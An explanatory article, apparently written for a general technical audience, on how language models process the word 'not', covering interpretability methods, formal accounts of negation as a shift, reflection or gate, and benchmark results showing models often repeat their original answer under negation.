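# How language models represent negation, and how far it can be steered

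## What must a model do to understand "not"?

Negation turns an expression into one with an opposed meaning, as "not" does in "Madrid is not in Spain". Every language has some form of it, and *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of a text, so negation comes up constantly in their training. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what such networks compute internally, studies how they handle it.

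*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is not the capital of Spain?" A good reply names a city other than Madrid, such as Paris or Lisbon. "A teaspoon" would also be logically correct, but it isn't a useful answer. The model has to keep most of the candidates that the affirmative question brings up, namely capital cities, and reject only the original answer, which is the one it gives to the same prompt without "not". It can't ignore "Spain", because the country determines which capital to reject.

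Recalling a fact is easier to explain. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They found that the model adds up separate contributions to reach its answer. Some components respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, without favoring the right one. Both groups raise Italy's score, so neither has to identify the answer alone. The contributions are independent enough that some support wrong answers. For example, when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a component that responds to the name still raises the score of "basketball".

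"Not" doesn't fit this picture well. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "not" can attach to any concept, so on its own it doesn't help determine which animal to name.

Suppose a model answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" by giving each candidate answer t the score a(t) + b(t) + n(t), where a comes from "Spain", b from "capital" and n from "not". The term n(t) would then be the same whichever country the question mentions. If it lowered all capitals equally, Madrid would stay ahead of Paris. If it favoured Paris strongly enough, the model would answer the Spanish question correctly, and the Italian and Polish ones too, but it would also reply "Paris" to "What is not the capital of France?". An effect that ignores the country can therefore produce correct answers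 to many negated questions without excluding anything. Real exclusion requires the effect of "not" to vary with the words it applies to.

### Kinds of negation

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) splits understanding a negated sentence into two tasks: spotting the negating expression and working out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. Sentences with similar wording can differ in scope. "He doesn't speak English fluently" negates the whole clause, while "He speaks English, but not fluently" negates only "fluently" and still says that he speaks English. In "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor", another of So and colleagues' examples, the negation doesn't affect the main claim that the man is my neighbor. A model that only detected "not" would treat all three sentences alike.

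Negating a whole claim reverses its truth value. So and colleagues define this "standard negation" step by step. To negate a simple sentence, they negate its main predicate. The negation of "P and Q" is "not P or not Q", the negation of "P or Q" is "not P and not Q", and the negation of "if P, then Q" is "P and not Q". Denying that someone submitted the report and attended the meeting therefore means that he failed to do at least one of them, which is a weaker claim than that he did neither.

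Antonyms and prefixes such as "un-" often don't reverse a sentence's truth value. Someone who feels indifferent is neither happy nor unhappy. "She is happy" and "she is unhappy" therefore cannot both be true but can both be false, which is why So and colleagues classify the pair as a contradiction and not as a strict negation. "Alive" and "dead" have no such middle ground, so in that case the antonym does reverse the truth value. Two sentences can also contradict each other without a negative word, as "she was born in France" and "she was born in Italy" do.

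*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 English expressions of negation: 167 words formed with affixes, meaning prefixes or suffixes ("unable", "careless"), 36 single words ("not", "without", "forbid") and 11 phrases ("no longer", "rather than"). Tan and Blanco note that earlier attempts to make models better at negation dealt mostly with "not", "n't" and "never". They trained BERT-large, an older language model, further to predict whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation, then tested it on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the training used affixes, and to 48.3% when it used single words. Both gains are small, but it is perhaps surprising that affixes helped more, since "not" is much more common than any prefixed word.

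The choice between a prefix and a separate "not" can also affect accuracy when the content stays the same. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions. The models answered 52.3% correctly with wordings such as "Is it incorrect that…?", but only 33.6% with "Is it not correct that…?". Negation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because English speakers also use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions in that style, against 23.5% of the prefixed ones. Accuracy didn't fall as far with "Is it not probable that…?", which also contains "not" and got 56.5% correct answers.

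In standard logic, double negation cancels out, so "it is not the case that no student came" means "some student came". *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests whether models respect this using pronouns. A later "she" can refer to the student after "a student came", but has no one to refer to after "no student came". After the double negation, it should have a referent again. Models often failed to distinguish the doubly negated sentences from the singly negated ones. They did better when the next sentence began with "in fact", which doesn't affect whether the pronoun has a referent. This suggests that they rely more on familiar wording than on the scope of the negation.

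Experiments on models' internals mostly leave this variety aside and test an explicit "not" or closely related words. Zhou and colleagues use prompts with an explicit marker such as "not", "no" or "cannot", and leave "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" for future work. Yoon and colleagues use "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) studies translation between several languages, and extracts its representations from sentences in which each language's main negating word applies to a verb.

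### The tools and their limits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. The running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, slightly simplified, its final state in a model with L layers is

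h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L),

where E is the token's starting vector and Aᵢ and Mᵢ are the outputs of the two kinds of component in layer i. The formula makes it tempting to treat the terms as independent. They are not, because each component computes its output from what the earlier ones have already written.

The A terms come from attention heads, the only components that move information from one token to another. At each position, a head assigns the tokens so far weights that add up to one, then copies over a weighted mixture of their information. The M terms come from MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position separately. Any influence of "not" on a later token must therefore pass through attention. However, the attention weights are a poor measure of that influence. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, the last token of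 a prompt places 64% to 80% of its attention, depending on the model, on itself and the first token. Heads seem to default to these two tokens when there is nothing in particular to copy from the others.

Much of the field works with directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) that researchers each take to stand for one property. The linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts correspond to such directions. If d is the direction for some property and h is an activation vector, the dot product h · d measures how strongly that property is present in h, and adding a multiple of d to h should strengthen it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier findings that directions for truth, sentiment, refusal and other properties causally affect output. The hypothesis does not specify how one property acts on another. Zhou and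 colleagues think it plausible that a model's state for "not Y" is the sum of its states for "not" and Y, but say this sum alone cannot explain how the model understands the phrase.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. To look for negation, Zhou and colleagues collected activations at the last token of the phrase Y from pairs of prompts with and without "not", reduced them to two dimensions, and fitted a line to separate the two groups. They then tested the line on held-out prompts. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not prove that the model uses it. The probe is trained separately from the model and may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. Such cues can help a classifier predict negation without seeing the negation itself. Tan and Blanco found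 that a plain logistic regression, given one sentence, predicted better than chance whether the next sentence would contain a negation.

Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on two paired prompts, say the capital question with and without "not", then repeats one run with a chosen activation replaced by its counterpart from the other, and looks at whether the output changes. One can score the change by a gap g: the log-probability of the answer the model gives under negation, minus that of the original answer. If g(neg) and g(orig) are the gaps on the two ordinary runs and g(patched) is the gap after an edit to the negated run, the fraction

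(g(neg) − g(patched)) / (g(neg) − g(orig))

is 0 when the edit does nothing and 1 when it fully restores the preference that held without "not". Yoon and colleagues use this measure for their interventions.

Patching poses three problems. Inserting "not" shifts every later token by one position, so the experimenter has to align the two prompts. The work of several components may overlap, so that replacing only one shows little; both Yoon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues patch several layers together for this sort of reason. A transplanted activation also adds something new as well as removing something, so when the answer flips, it can be hard to tell whether the addition or the removal caused the change.

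The logit lens translates a model's internal vectors into words. A model's last step is to multiply the residual stream by a matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the model and lists the tokens whose scores the vector raises or lowers most. Because the residual stream is a sum, the lens also works on the output of a single component, up to a rescaling step at the end. It captures only the vector's direct effect on the output. If a vector acts only by changing what later layers do, the listed tokens may make no sense, and a signal for "not" could well work this way.

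Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty. A network may represent many more properties than its vectors have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a second, small network to rewrite each activation x as a sum of learned features,

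x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … ,

where each fₖ is a direction and most of the coefficients cₖ are zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, and the penalty keeps the list of active features short. The features were easier to interpret than neurons or the products of older statistical methods, by an automated score, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost gone in the last. Nor is the reconstruction exact. Whatever the features miss ends up in an error term that nobody has labelled.

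Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The usual recipe begins with pairs of sentences that differ only in polarity, that is, in whether they are affirmative or negated: "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Subtracting the activation on the affirmative sentence from that on its negated twin, and averaging over N pairs, gives the negation direction:

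d = (1/N) Σᵢ (h_neg,i − h_pos,i).

During a new run the experimenter replaces the activation h by

h′ = h + αd,

where the number α sets the strength. A positive α should add negation, and a negative α should remove it. Nguyen and colleagues average over 150 pairs per language and try strengths of 2, 4 and 6, keeping whichever works best on a separate set of sentences; they say openly that no principle dictates the choice. If steering works, adding d is enough to change the output. Whether the model makes the same change to its own activations when it reads "not" is a further question, and patching is better placed to answer it.

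### Contents and operators

"Not" is an operator, a function that changes what other representations mean or do. "France", by contrast, is a content. It brings its own associations to a prompt, and a model can make use of them whatever else the prompt contains. A vector can express the contribution of "France", but expressing the contribution of "not" in full requires a rule that takes the representation of any Y and returns something suitable for "not Y". That rule could be a fixed direction, a reflection or a gate.

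Most of the tools above look for vectors, and so they find contents more readily. The average in the steering recipe is the clearest case. Write the difference within each pair as

h_neg,i − h_pos,i = d + rᵢ,

where d is the part common to all pairs and rᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i. By construction the rᵢ average to zero. If "not" does one thing to "finish" and another to "happy", that difference sits in the rᵢ, and the averaging throws it away. A linear probe has a similar bias, since it looks for one boundary with all the negated sentences on the same side. So does a sparse autoencoder, in which a feature may grow or shrink from one sentence to the next but always points the same way.

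Such methods are best suited to finding a marker that means "a negation applies here". This marker is a piece of content about an operator. Later layers may use it to carry out the negation, or it may sit in the residual stream with little effect on the answer. The features that Cunningham and colleagues describe, such as those for parts of surnames, words beginning with "w" and legal terms, illustrate what the method finds well. One of their features responds to the apostrophe in "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't", so it tracks how a negation is spelled rather than carrying it out.

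Detecting an operator requires varying what it operates on. A simple test with the capital questions is to apply the same edit to the one about Spain and the one about France, and see whether it rules out Madrid in the first and Paris in the second. One fixed vector could pass this test, but only if some later component combines it with the country in the question.

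## What form could negation take in a model's activations?

Three formulas cover most proposals for how a model might represent negation. In each, h is an activation on the affirmative sentence and h′ is the corresponding activation on the negated one.

A shift adds the same vector n to every sentence:

h′ = h + n.

The steering recipe assumes this form, with the negation direction d as its estimate of n.

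A reflection reverses one component of the activation:

h′ = h − 2(u·h)u,

where u is a vector of length one. Subtracting (u·h)u once would bring the component along u to zero, and subtracting it twice carries it the same distance to the other side. Everything else in h stays the same. An experimenter can also apply this formula to activations directly, in place of the usual added vector.

A gate removes some content when the sentence is negated:

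h′ = h − g(p)c.

Here c is content that some component normally adds to h, p is the polarity, and g(p) is a number that is 0 for affirmative sentences and larger for negated ones. When g is 1, the gate removes c completely. In the question about Spain's capital, c might be whatever raises the score of Madrid. In the question about France, it would be whatever raises the score of Paris, so the same rule would remove a different vector.

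A transformer could implement any of the three, because each one adds a vector to the residual stream. The important difference is whether that vector depends on the content. The formulas also overlap. If c is the component of h along u, the gate becomes h − g(u·h)u, which deletes that component when g = 1 and is the reflection when g = 2. Values in between reverse the component and shrink it.

### Swapping true and false

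Suppose a model represents truth on a single axis, with true statements at +1 and false ones at −1. Negation should swap the two, but no constant shift can do this, because moving a true statement to −1 takes a shift of −2 and moving a false one to +1 takes a shift of +2. Adding −2 to a false statement moves it to −3, even further from +1. An experimenter who tested that shift only on true statements wouldn't notice the problem.

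A reflection multiplies the value by −1, so it works for both true and false statements. Applying it twice restores the original value, whereas adding −2 twice takes a true statement from 1 to −3.

In *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010) represent the two truth values as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "not" as the matrix that swaps them. This matrix is the reflection with u = (1, −1)/√2. For the vector (1, 0), the formula subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (0, 1). Swapping is enough because a sentence has only two possible values in this scheme, whereas a word such as "blue" has no single opposite.

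### A shift that a later layer reads

A constant shift can still represent negation if it acts on its own axis. Let x be +1 if the affirmative content is true and −1 if it is false, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The word "not" then adds −2 to p and leaves x unchanged, whatever the sentence is about. The truth value of the whole sentence is the product xp, which some later component has to compute.

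A weighted sum of x and p, even with a constant added, cannot equal xp in all four cases. Suppose ax + bp + k = xp. Adding the equations for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives 2k = 2, but adding those for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives 2k = −2, so no value of k works. The additive score for the capital question failed for a similar reason.

An absolute value is enough, however:

xp = |x + p| − 1.

When x and p agree, their sum is 2 or −2 and the result is 1. When they disagree, the sum is 0 and the result is −1. A network can compute the absolute value with two ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero:

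|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

MLP layers contain thousands of units of this kind, or smoother versions of them, so the calculation is well within their reach.

A direction and a gate can therefore be two stages of one process. Before the MLP layer, negation shifts every sentence by −2 along the polarity axis. After the layer, negation changes the output from x to −x, a change of −2 for true statements and +2 for false ones. This is both a reflection and a gate, with polarity controlling what happens to x. Two teams studying different layers of the same model could easily disagree about which form negation takes. One account of truth in language models similarly includes a direction along which polarity determines the sign.

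The choice of layer also matters for the averaging recipe. Suppose the experimenter averages the differences over equal numbers of true and false statements. Before the MLP layer, the average keeps the shift of −2. After it, the changes of −2 and +2 cancel, so the average shows no sign of negation even though the model has negated every statement correctly. If all the statements are true, the average after the MLP layer is −2, which looks like a useful negation direction but fails on false statements.

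The small circuit gets double negation wrong. Two additions of −2 take p from +1 to −3, and |x − 3| − 1 equals 1 for a true statement and 3 for a false one, so the false statement still scores higher, as it does after one negation. For double negation to cancel, the model has to bring p back to +1, which takes a further computation that detects the existing negation. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* reports that models confuse single and double negation. A polarity signal that accumulates this way would produce that confusion, but so would several other things.

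### Tests that separate the forms

The formulas predict different results in experiments that researchers can run with the tools already described:

| Test | Shift | Reflection | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change the same vector for every content? | Yes | No, but it always lies along u | No, it varies with c |
| Does the sign of the change depend on the content? | No | Yes | Yes, it depends on c |
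| Does double negation cancel? | No, the shift doubles | Yes | Only if p returns to its affirmative value |
| Does copying only the polarity signal suffice? | Only if a later component reads it | No, the content itself has to change | Yes, if the copy arrives before the gate acts |

To run the first test, a researcher subtracts the affirmative activation from the negated one in many pairs of sentences and compares the differences. If they all point the same way and have about the same length, a shift describes them well. The sign test needs sentences from both sides of the axis, such as true and false statements. With true statements alone, a researcher can't distinguish a shift from a reflection, since both move every statement from near +1 to near −1.

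Double negation is a good test for truth values but a poor one for words that come in degrees. "Not bad" is usually weaker praise than "good", so a model whose activation for "not bad" falls short of its activation for "good" may be representing the difference in meaning correctly.

The most informative test for a two-stage process is to copy only the component along the supposed polarity axis from the negated run into the affirmative one. If the answer changes, some later component must be combining polarity with the content, because the researcher copied no content. Repeating the experiment layer by layer should show where this happens, because copying works before the model combines the two and stops working afterwards. Failure at every layer is harder to interpret, because the model may not keep polarity on one axis or the researcher may have picked the wrong one.

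### Removing a word's meaning

Researchers in distributional semantics were comparing such forms before transformers existed. Their field represents a word by a vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Opposites are hard to represent this way. "Hot" and "cold", for example, occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors are similar, and nothing in the method marks them as opposed.

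In 2003 Widdows and Peters proposed a form of negation for search engines. As *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) explains, a user might search for "rock" and want the geological sense only. The method takes the vector a for "rock" and removes whatever it shares with the vector b for "music":

a′ = a − ((a·b)/(b·b)) b.

The result is the projection of a onto the subspace of all vectors at right angles to b. If "rock" were 2 on a geology axis and 3 on a music axis, the projection would leave (2, 0). A reflection would give (2, −3), which is opposed to music, and the user didn't ask for that. According to *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics*, projection did very well against ordinary Boolean search. One advantage is that projection also lowers the scores of words related to "music", while a Boolean NOT excludes only documents that contain the word itself.

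Projection is a gate with g = 1. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so the lost component doesn't come back. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013) point out in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* that the operation also needs two words, one to keep and one to exclude. It gives a vector for "rock NOT music" but none for "not music" alone. The entire orthogonal subspace could represent "not music", but in a 300-dimensional space it has 299 dimensions, so it excludes very little. Lewis (2020) adds in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics* that a word and its negation would then be different kinds of object.

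Hermann and colleagues want "not red" to remain close to other colours. They divide a word's vector into a domain part, which "red" and "blue" share, and a value part, which distinguishes them. Negation leaves the domain d alone, and reverses and shrinks the value v:

(d, v) → (d, −μv), with 0 < μ < 1.

In terms of the gate, this is g = 1 + μ, which falls between deleting the value and reflecting it. The factor μ shrinks the value to account for "not bad" being less positive than "good". With μ = 0.5, a value of 1 becomes −0.5 after one negation and 0.25 after two, so "not not good" is still positive but much weaker than "good".

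Their model gives each word a vector v for its content and a matrix M for its effect on other words. To combine words a and b, it adds M_a v_b and M_b v_a. The phrase "not a" should equal J v_a, where J is the matrix that preserves the domain and multiplies the value by −μ. For this to hold for every word a, M_not has to equal J and v_not has to be zero, so "not" has no content of its own and only acts on other words.

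The model also needs a matrix for the whole phrase, because "not blue" goes on to combine with "car". The simplest rule adds the two words' matrices. But "not blue" should act on "car" the same way "blue" does, which would require M_not to be zero, and M_not is J. If J carries over, the negation spreads outside its scope and the result is not quite a car. Hermann and colleagues solve this by giving each word a number that controls how far its effect carries, and setting it to 0 for "not". The proposal is purely theoretical, with no experiments.

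A transformer can't adopt the solution directly because it doesn't store a matrix for each word. "Not" enters as a token with a starting vector, like any other token, so it always contributes some content. The weights in the layers, which are the same for every sentence, have to perform the operation, and the vector for "not" can only trigger it.

### One mirror or many?

*Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a single reflection could turn many different words into their counterparts, such as "king" into "queen" or "Tokyo" into "Japan". The standard method adds a difference vector, such as "woman" minus "man", to go in one direction and subtracts it to go in the other, so the user has to know which to do for each word. On pairs of capitals and countries, this method found the right word 64% of the time when the correct choice was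 supplied. Adding the vector to every word succeeded 32% of the time, and subtracting it from every word 30%.

A reflection doesn't need to be told. Ishibashi and colleagues use a general version in which the mirror can lie anywhere:

v′ = v − 2 (((v − m)·a)/(a·a)) a,

where a is at right angles to the mirror and m is a point on it. The same formula takes "king" to "queen" and "queen" to "king". A word such as "person" should lie on the mirror and stay put.

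A single reflection trained on 1,354 pairs of antonyms got none of 290 other pairs right, with either of two sets of word vectors. It left all 1,000 control words unchanged, but so would a formula that did nothing. On capitals and countries, it got 36% and 26% right. Antonyms may have done so badly because a reflection can only move words along the line a. It can swap "hot" with "cold" and "rich" with "poor" only if the two pairs differ along the same line, and apparently they don't.

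Accuracy on antonyms rose to 28.8% and 33.5% when a small network chose a separate mirror for each word. However, requiring a reflection then constrains the result very little. Any two different vectors have a mirror that swaps them, so a network free to choose the mirror could send a word anywhere. Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge that applying the operation twice may no longer return the original word, because the second step can use a different mirror. Choosing a mirror for each word did keep the control words in place. An ordinary network without mirrors was slightly more accurate on antonyms, at 35.9% and 36.7%, but it left only 1% to 2% of the control words unchanged.

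Letting the change depend on the content helped in a separate experiment on adjectives. Rimell, Mabona and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Negate Adjectives with Bilinear Models*, trained several models on about 20,000 pairs of antonyms. Their main model also received a vector for the word's domain, which was the average of related words. For "cold", these would be other words for temperature. The domain vector z multiplies the word vector x inside the network, so it decides which features of x the network changes. In simplified form,

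hidden layer = σ((Wz)x),

where W is a three-dimensional array of learned weights and σ is a nonlinear function.

The word closest to this model's output was a correct antonym 66% of the time, compared with 36% for a plain linear map, y = Wx. A reflection through the origin is a linear map, so the plain model could have learned one if a single reflection had been enough. Giving the linear map the domain as an extra input raised its score only to 39%. That input can only add the same vector for every word in a domain, so this model's advantage seems to come from the multiplication.

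The comparison is imperfect because a nonlinear network with the domain as an extra input also scored 36%, even though networks of that type can approximate multiplication. Perhaps such a network could represent the right function but had trouble learning it from 20,000 pairs. The main model also relied partly on having seen related words in training. When Rimell and colleagues removed those words, such as "hot" and "tepid" for the test word "cold", its score dropped from 66% to 52%, still well above the linear map's 32% under the same conditions.

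The gate in this experiment responds to the domain rather than to polarity. The model always negates, and the domain determines how. A language model would need to control both whether to negate and what to change. Antonyms are only a rough guide to "not", but if even they need a change that varies with the content, one fixed vector is unlikely to produce the full effect of "not" without later processing.

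### Logical negation and likely alternatives

Lewis goes back to projection and removes the mismatch between a word and its negation by representing both as matrices. The matrix for "mammal" is a weighted sum of matrices for dogs, cats, whales and so on, scaled so that no direction has a strength above 1. The negation is the identity matrix minus the word:

not X = I − X.

Replacing X with I − X reflects each strength around ½, so a direction in which X has strength 1 gets strength 0, and one with 0.6 gets 0.4. Double negation cancels exactly, because I − (I − X) = X.

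The formula also reverses entailment, as logical negation should. In this framework, "dog" entails "mammal" if the matrix for "mammal" equals the matrix for "dog" plus some D with no negative strengths. Then I − dog = (I − mammal) + D, so "not a mammal" entails "not a dog". Under two of Lewis's three rules for combining a noun with a verb, the meaning of "non-dogs run" is the meaning of "run" minus the meaning of "dogs run". This is a gate with g = 1, and the noun determines what it removes.

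Lewis tested the idea on pairs of short sentences such as "summer finish" and "season end", where the first entails the second but not vice versa. The score was the probability that an entailing pair ranks above a non-entailing one, so 0.5 is chance. In the best setting, elementwise multiplication of the two matrices scored 0.960 without negation, 0.931 with the verb negated and 0.950 with both words negated. With only the noun negated, it scored 0.874, below the 0.921 from comparing the nouns alone. Lewis has no explanation for the drop. Even the high scores are weak evidence, because all the non-entailing pairs are entailing pairs in reverse order, and the nouns alone are usually enough to rank them correctly.

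Logically correct negation can still give odd results in conversation. Rodatz, Shaikh and Yeh (2021), in *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, compare "This is not an apple; this is an orange" with "This is not an apple; this is a paper". The first is more natural, but apples and oranges have a lot in common, so subtracting "apple" removes much of "orange" and leaves "paper" unchanged. The domain part of Hermann and colleagues' proposal is meant to prevent this, but Rodatz and colleagues object that the proposal includes no scalable way to extract domains and values from text.

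They leave the negation as it is and combine it with a context. For "apple", the context is a weighted sum of broader categories, in which "fruit" counts for more than "entity". Suppose "apple" has strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0 in the directions for apples, oranges and paper. Its negation is then 0, 0.4 and 1, so paper is strongest. If the context has strengths of 1, 1 and 0.1, multiplying the two gives 0, 0.4 and 0.1, and orange becomes strongest. In their experiments, the best combination used Lewis's subtraction, and its results had a correlation of 0.635 with human ratings of how plausible the alternatives were.

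A language model often gets this context from the prompt. In the question about Spain, for example, it comes from the word "capital". But "This is not an apple" doesn't mention fruit, so the model would have to supply that category itself.

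## How often do models get "not" wrong, and is the signal missing?

The simplest test of negation checks whether adding "not" to the prompt makes a model drop its original answer, even if the replacement is a poor one. BERT mostly failed this test in 2019, and in 2026 a group of newer models still repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases.

### Early tests

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added a negated version of each fact in a large fill-in-the-blank collection. Given "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", BERT-large ranked "fly" first both times and gave it a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. For most models and sets of facts, the rankings of candidate words with and without "not" had a correlation above 85%. As a check, they also compared affirmative sentences about different subjects, such as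 the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. Changing the subject usually altered the ranking more than adding "not" did. But "not" sometimes changed the predictions, as when BERT-large switched from Toyota to Ferrari, Fiat and BMW after "Lexus is not owned by".

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text, so they trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. It reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but got only about 20% of the unseen ones right. When they trained it further on sentences labeled "true" or "false", it classified every new sentence correctly. So the network could learn the distinction, but not from more examples alone. However, the perfect score is much less impressive because the corpus had only 20 adjectives and two sentence patterns.

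Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) compared the probabilities of a true and a false completion. For example, "insect" makes a true sentence after "A hammer is not an". BERT preferred the true completion in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. On a second set of sentences, BERT-large got all the negated sentences right when they were ones people might actually write, and none right when they were less natural. The set was tiny (the percentages move in steps of 12.5, which suggests eight items per condition), but the result raises a problem for later benchmarks too. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that a hammer is not an insect, so a model may fail on such a sentence partly because it is strange.

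Larger models didn't solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo models of several sizes prompts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of". The larger models were more likely to continue with a word that would be correct without the negation. When the prompt first stated that an expectorant is a type of medicine, the error rate rose sharply, because the models tended to repeat words from the prompt. On tests of reasoning with negation, most models did no better than chance, except the latest ones with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests.

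*This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could label 381,300 sentences, generated from a database of word meanings, as true or false. The researchers made false statements by swapping in an unrelated word, so that "Bills are commonly part of birds" became "Bills are commonly part of human bodies", and then negated both the true and the false statements. The table gives two models' accuracy on each type of sentence, with the sentences about bills as examples.

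| Model | "commonly part of birds" (true) | "never part of birds" (false) | "commonly part of human bodies" (false) | "never part of human bodies" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 96.3% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 86.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 6.2% |

LLaMA-65B labeled nearly every sentence true. Flan-T5-xxl, which was instruction-tuned, distinguished true affirmative sentences from false ones but labeled nearly every negated sentence false. A constant shift along a truth axis would produce this result, and so would the crude rule that a negative word means "false". Under either explanation, the model did very well on three of the four sentence types without reversing truth values for negation, and a benchmark that left out the fourth type, true negated sentences, would have missed the failure.

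### Current models

Yoon and colleagues built a much broader test from six existing benchmarks. Two have questions about facts, such as the capital of India or a person's occupation. Another two have questions about a supplied text describing invented people, such as who someone's father-in-law is. The last two have questions about pictures, such as the color of a shirt. A program parsed each question, found the verb that relates the answer to the rest of the question, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" there. The choice of verb matters because many questions contain several, and negating one inside a description would change which person or object the question is about.

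GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, clear, and a negation of the whole original question. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs, leaving 105,048. Most of the rejected questions failed the last criterion, and 84% of those contained "never". For example, "What is never the capital of India?" adds a claim about time to the original question. Three human annotators also found this criterion difficult, and all three agreed on only 77% of 240 sampled questions.

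Yoon and colleagues score each pair in three stages:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. If so, did its answer to the negated question differ in meaning from its original answer?
3. If it differed, was the new answer of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals?

Each stage counts only the cases that passed the one before. The averages below give every benchmark equal weight.

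| Model | Original answer correct | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

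The models' main problem is that they often don't change their answer. When they do, they nearly always name something of the right kind. The two commercial models in the table, GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, answer more of the original questions correctly than the open models, but this advantage doesn't carry over to negation. Within the Gemma family, larger models do better, contrary to what Truong and colleagues found with GPT-Neo.

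The ranking is only approximate because each model's figures cover the questions that it answered correctly, so no two rows involve quite the same questions. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so they took only the four text benchmarks. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna's average falls to 42.4%, below OLMo's 46.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5's falls to 54.8%. Results also vary widely between benchmarks. Llama changed its answer in only 13.5% of cases on one set of factual prompts, which are unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". On one of the benchmarks with invented people, no model exceeded 43%.

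Yoon and colleagues had the open models always choose the most probable next token, but they don't give the reasoning settings for the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. If these models answered immediately, reasoning first might have helped them correct many of the repeats. The failures are more serious if the models had already reasoned through the question. We therefore can't tell from the figures how often these models would misread "not" with extended reasoning switched on.

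GPT-5.6 Luna also graded all the answers, including its own. On a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 98% of judgments about whether an answer was a repeat. Grading errors therefore probably don't explain failure rates this high, although the sample didn't include GPT-5.6 Luna's grading of its own answers. The scoring is also lenient, because nobody checks whether a new answer is correct for the negated question. If someone has two occupations and the model swaps one for the other, the change counts as a success. Yoon and colleagues prevented this in one benchmark by keeping only questions with a single correct answer.

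Ettinger's point about natural sentences could also mean that the benchmark overstates how often models fail to process "not". "What is not the capital of Spain?" has no obvious purpose, and "not" could easily be a typing error. The benchmark contains many such questions because Yoon and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject questions merely for being unusual. Some repeats may come from reading "not" as a mistake, and the experiment can't separate these from failures to process it. A useful comparison would ask about the same facts in a setting where the negated question makes sense, such as a quiz that asks for a wrong answer.

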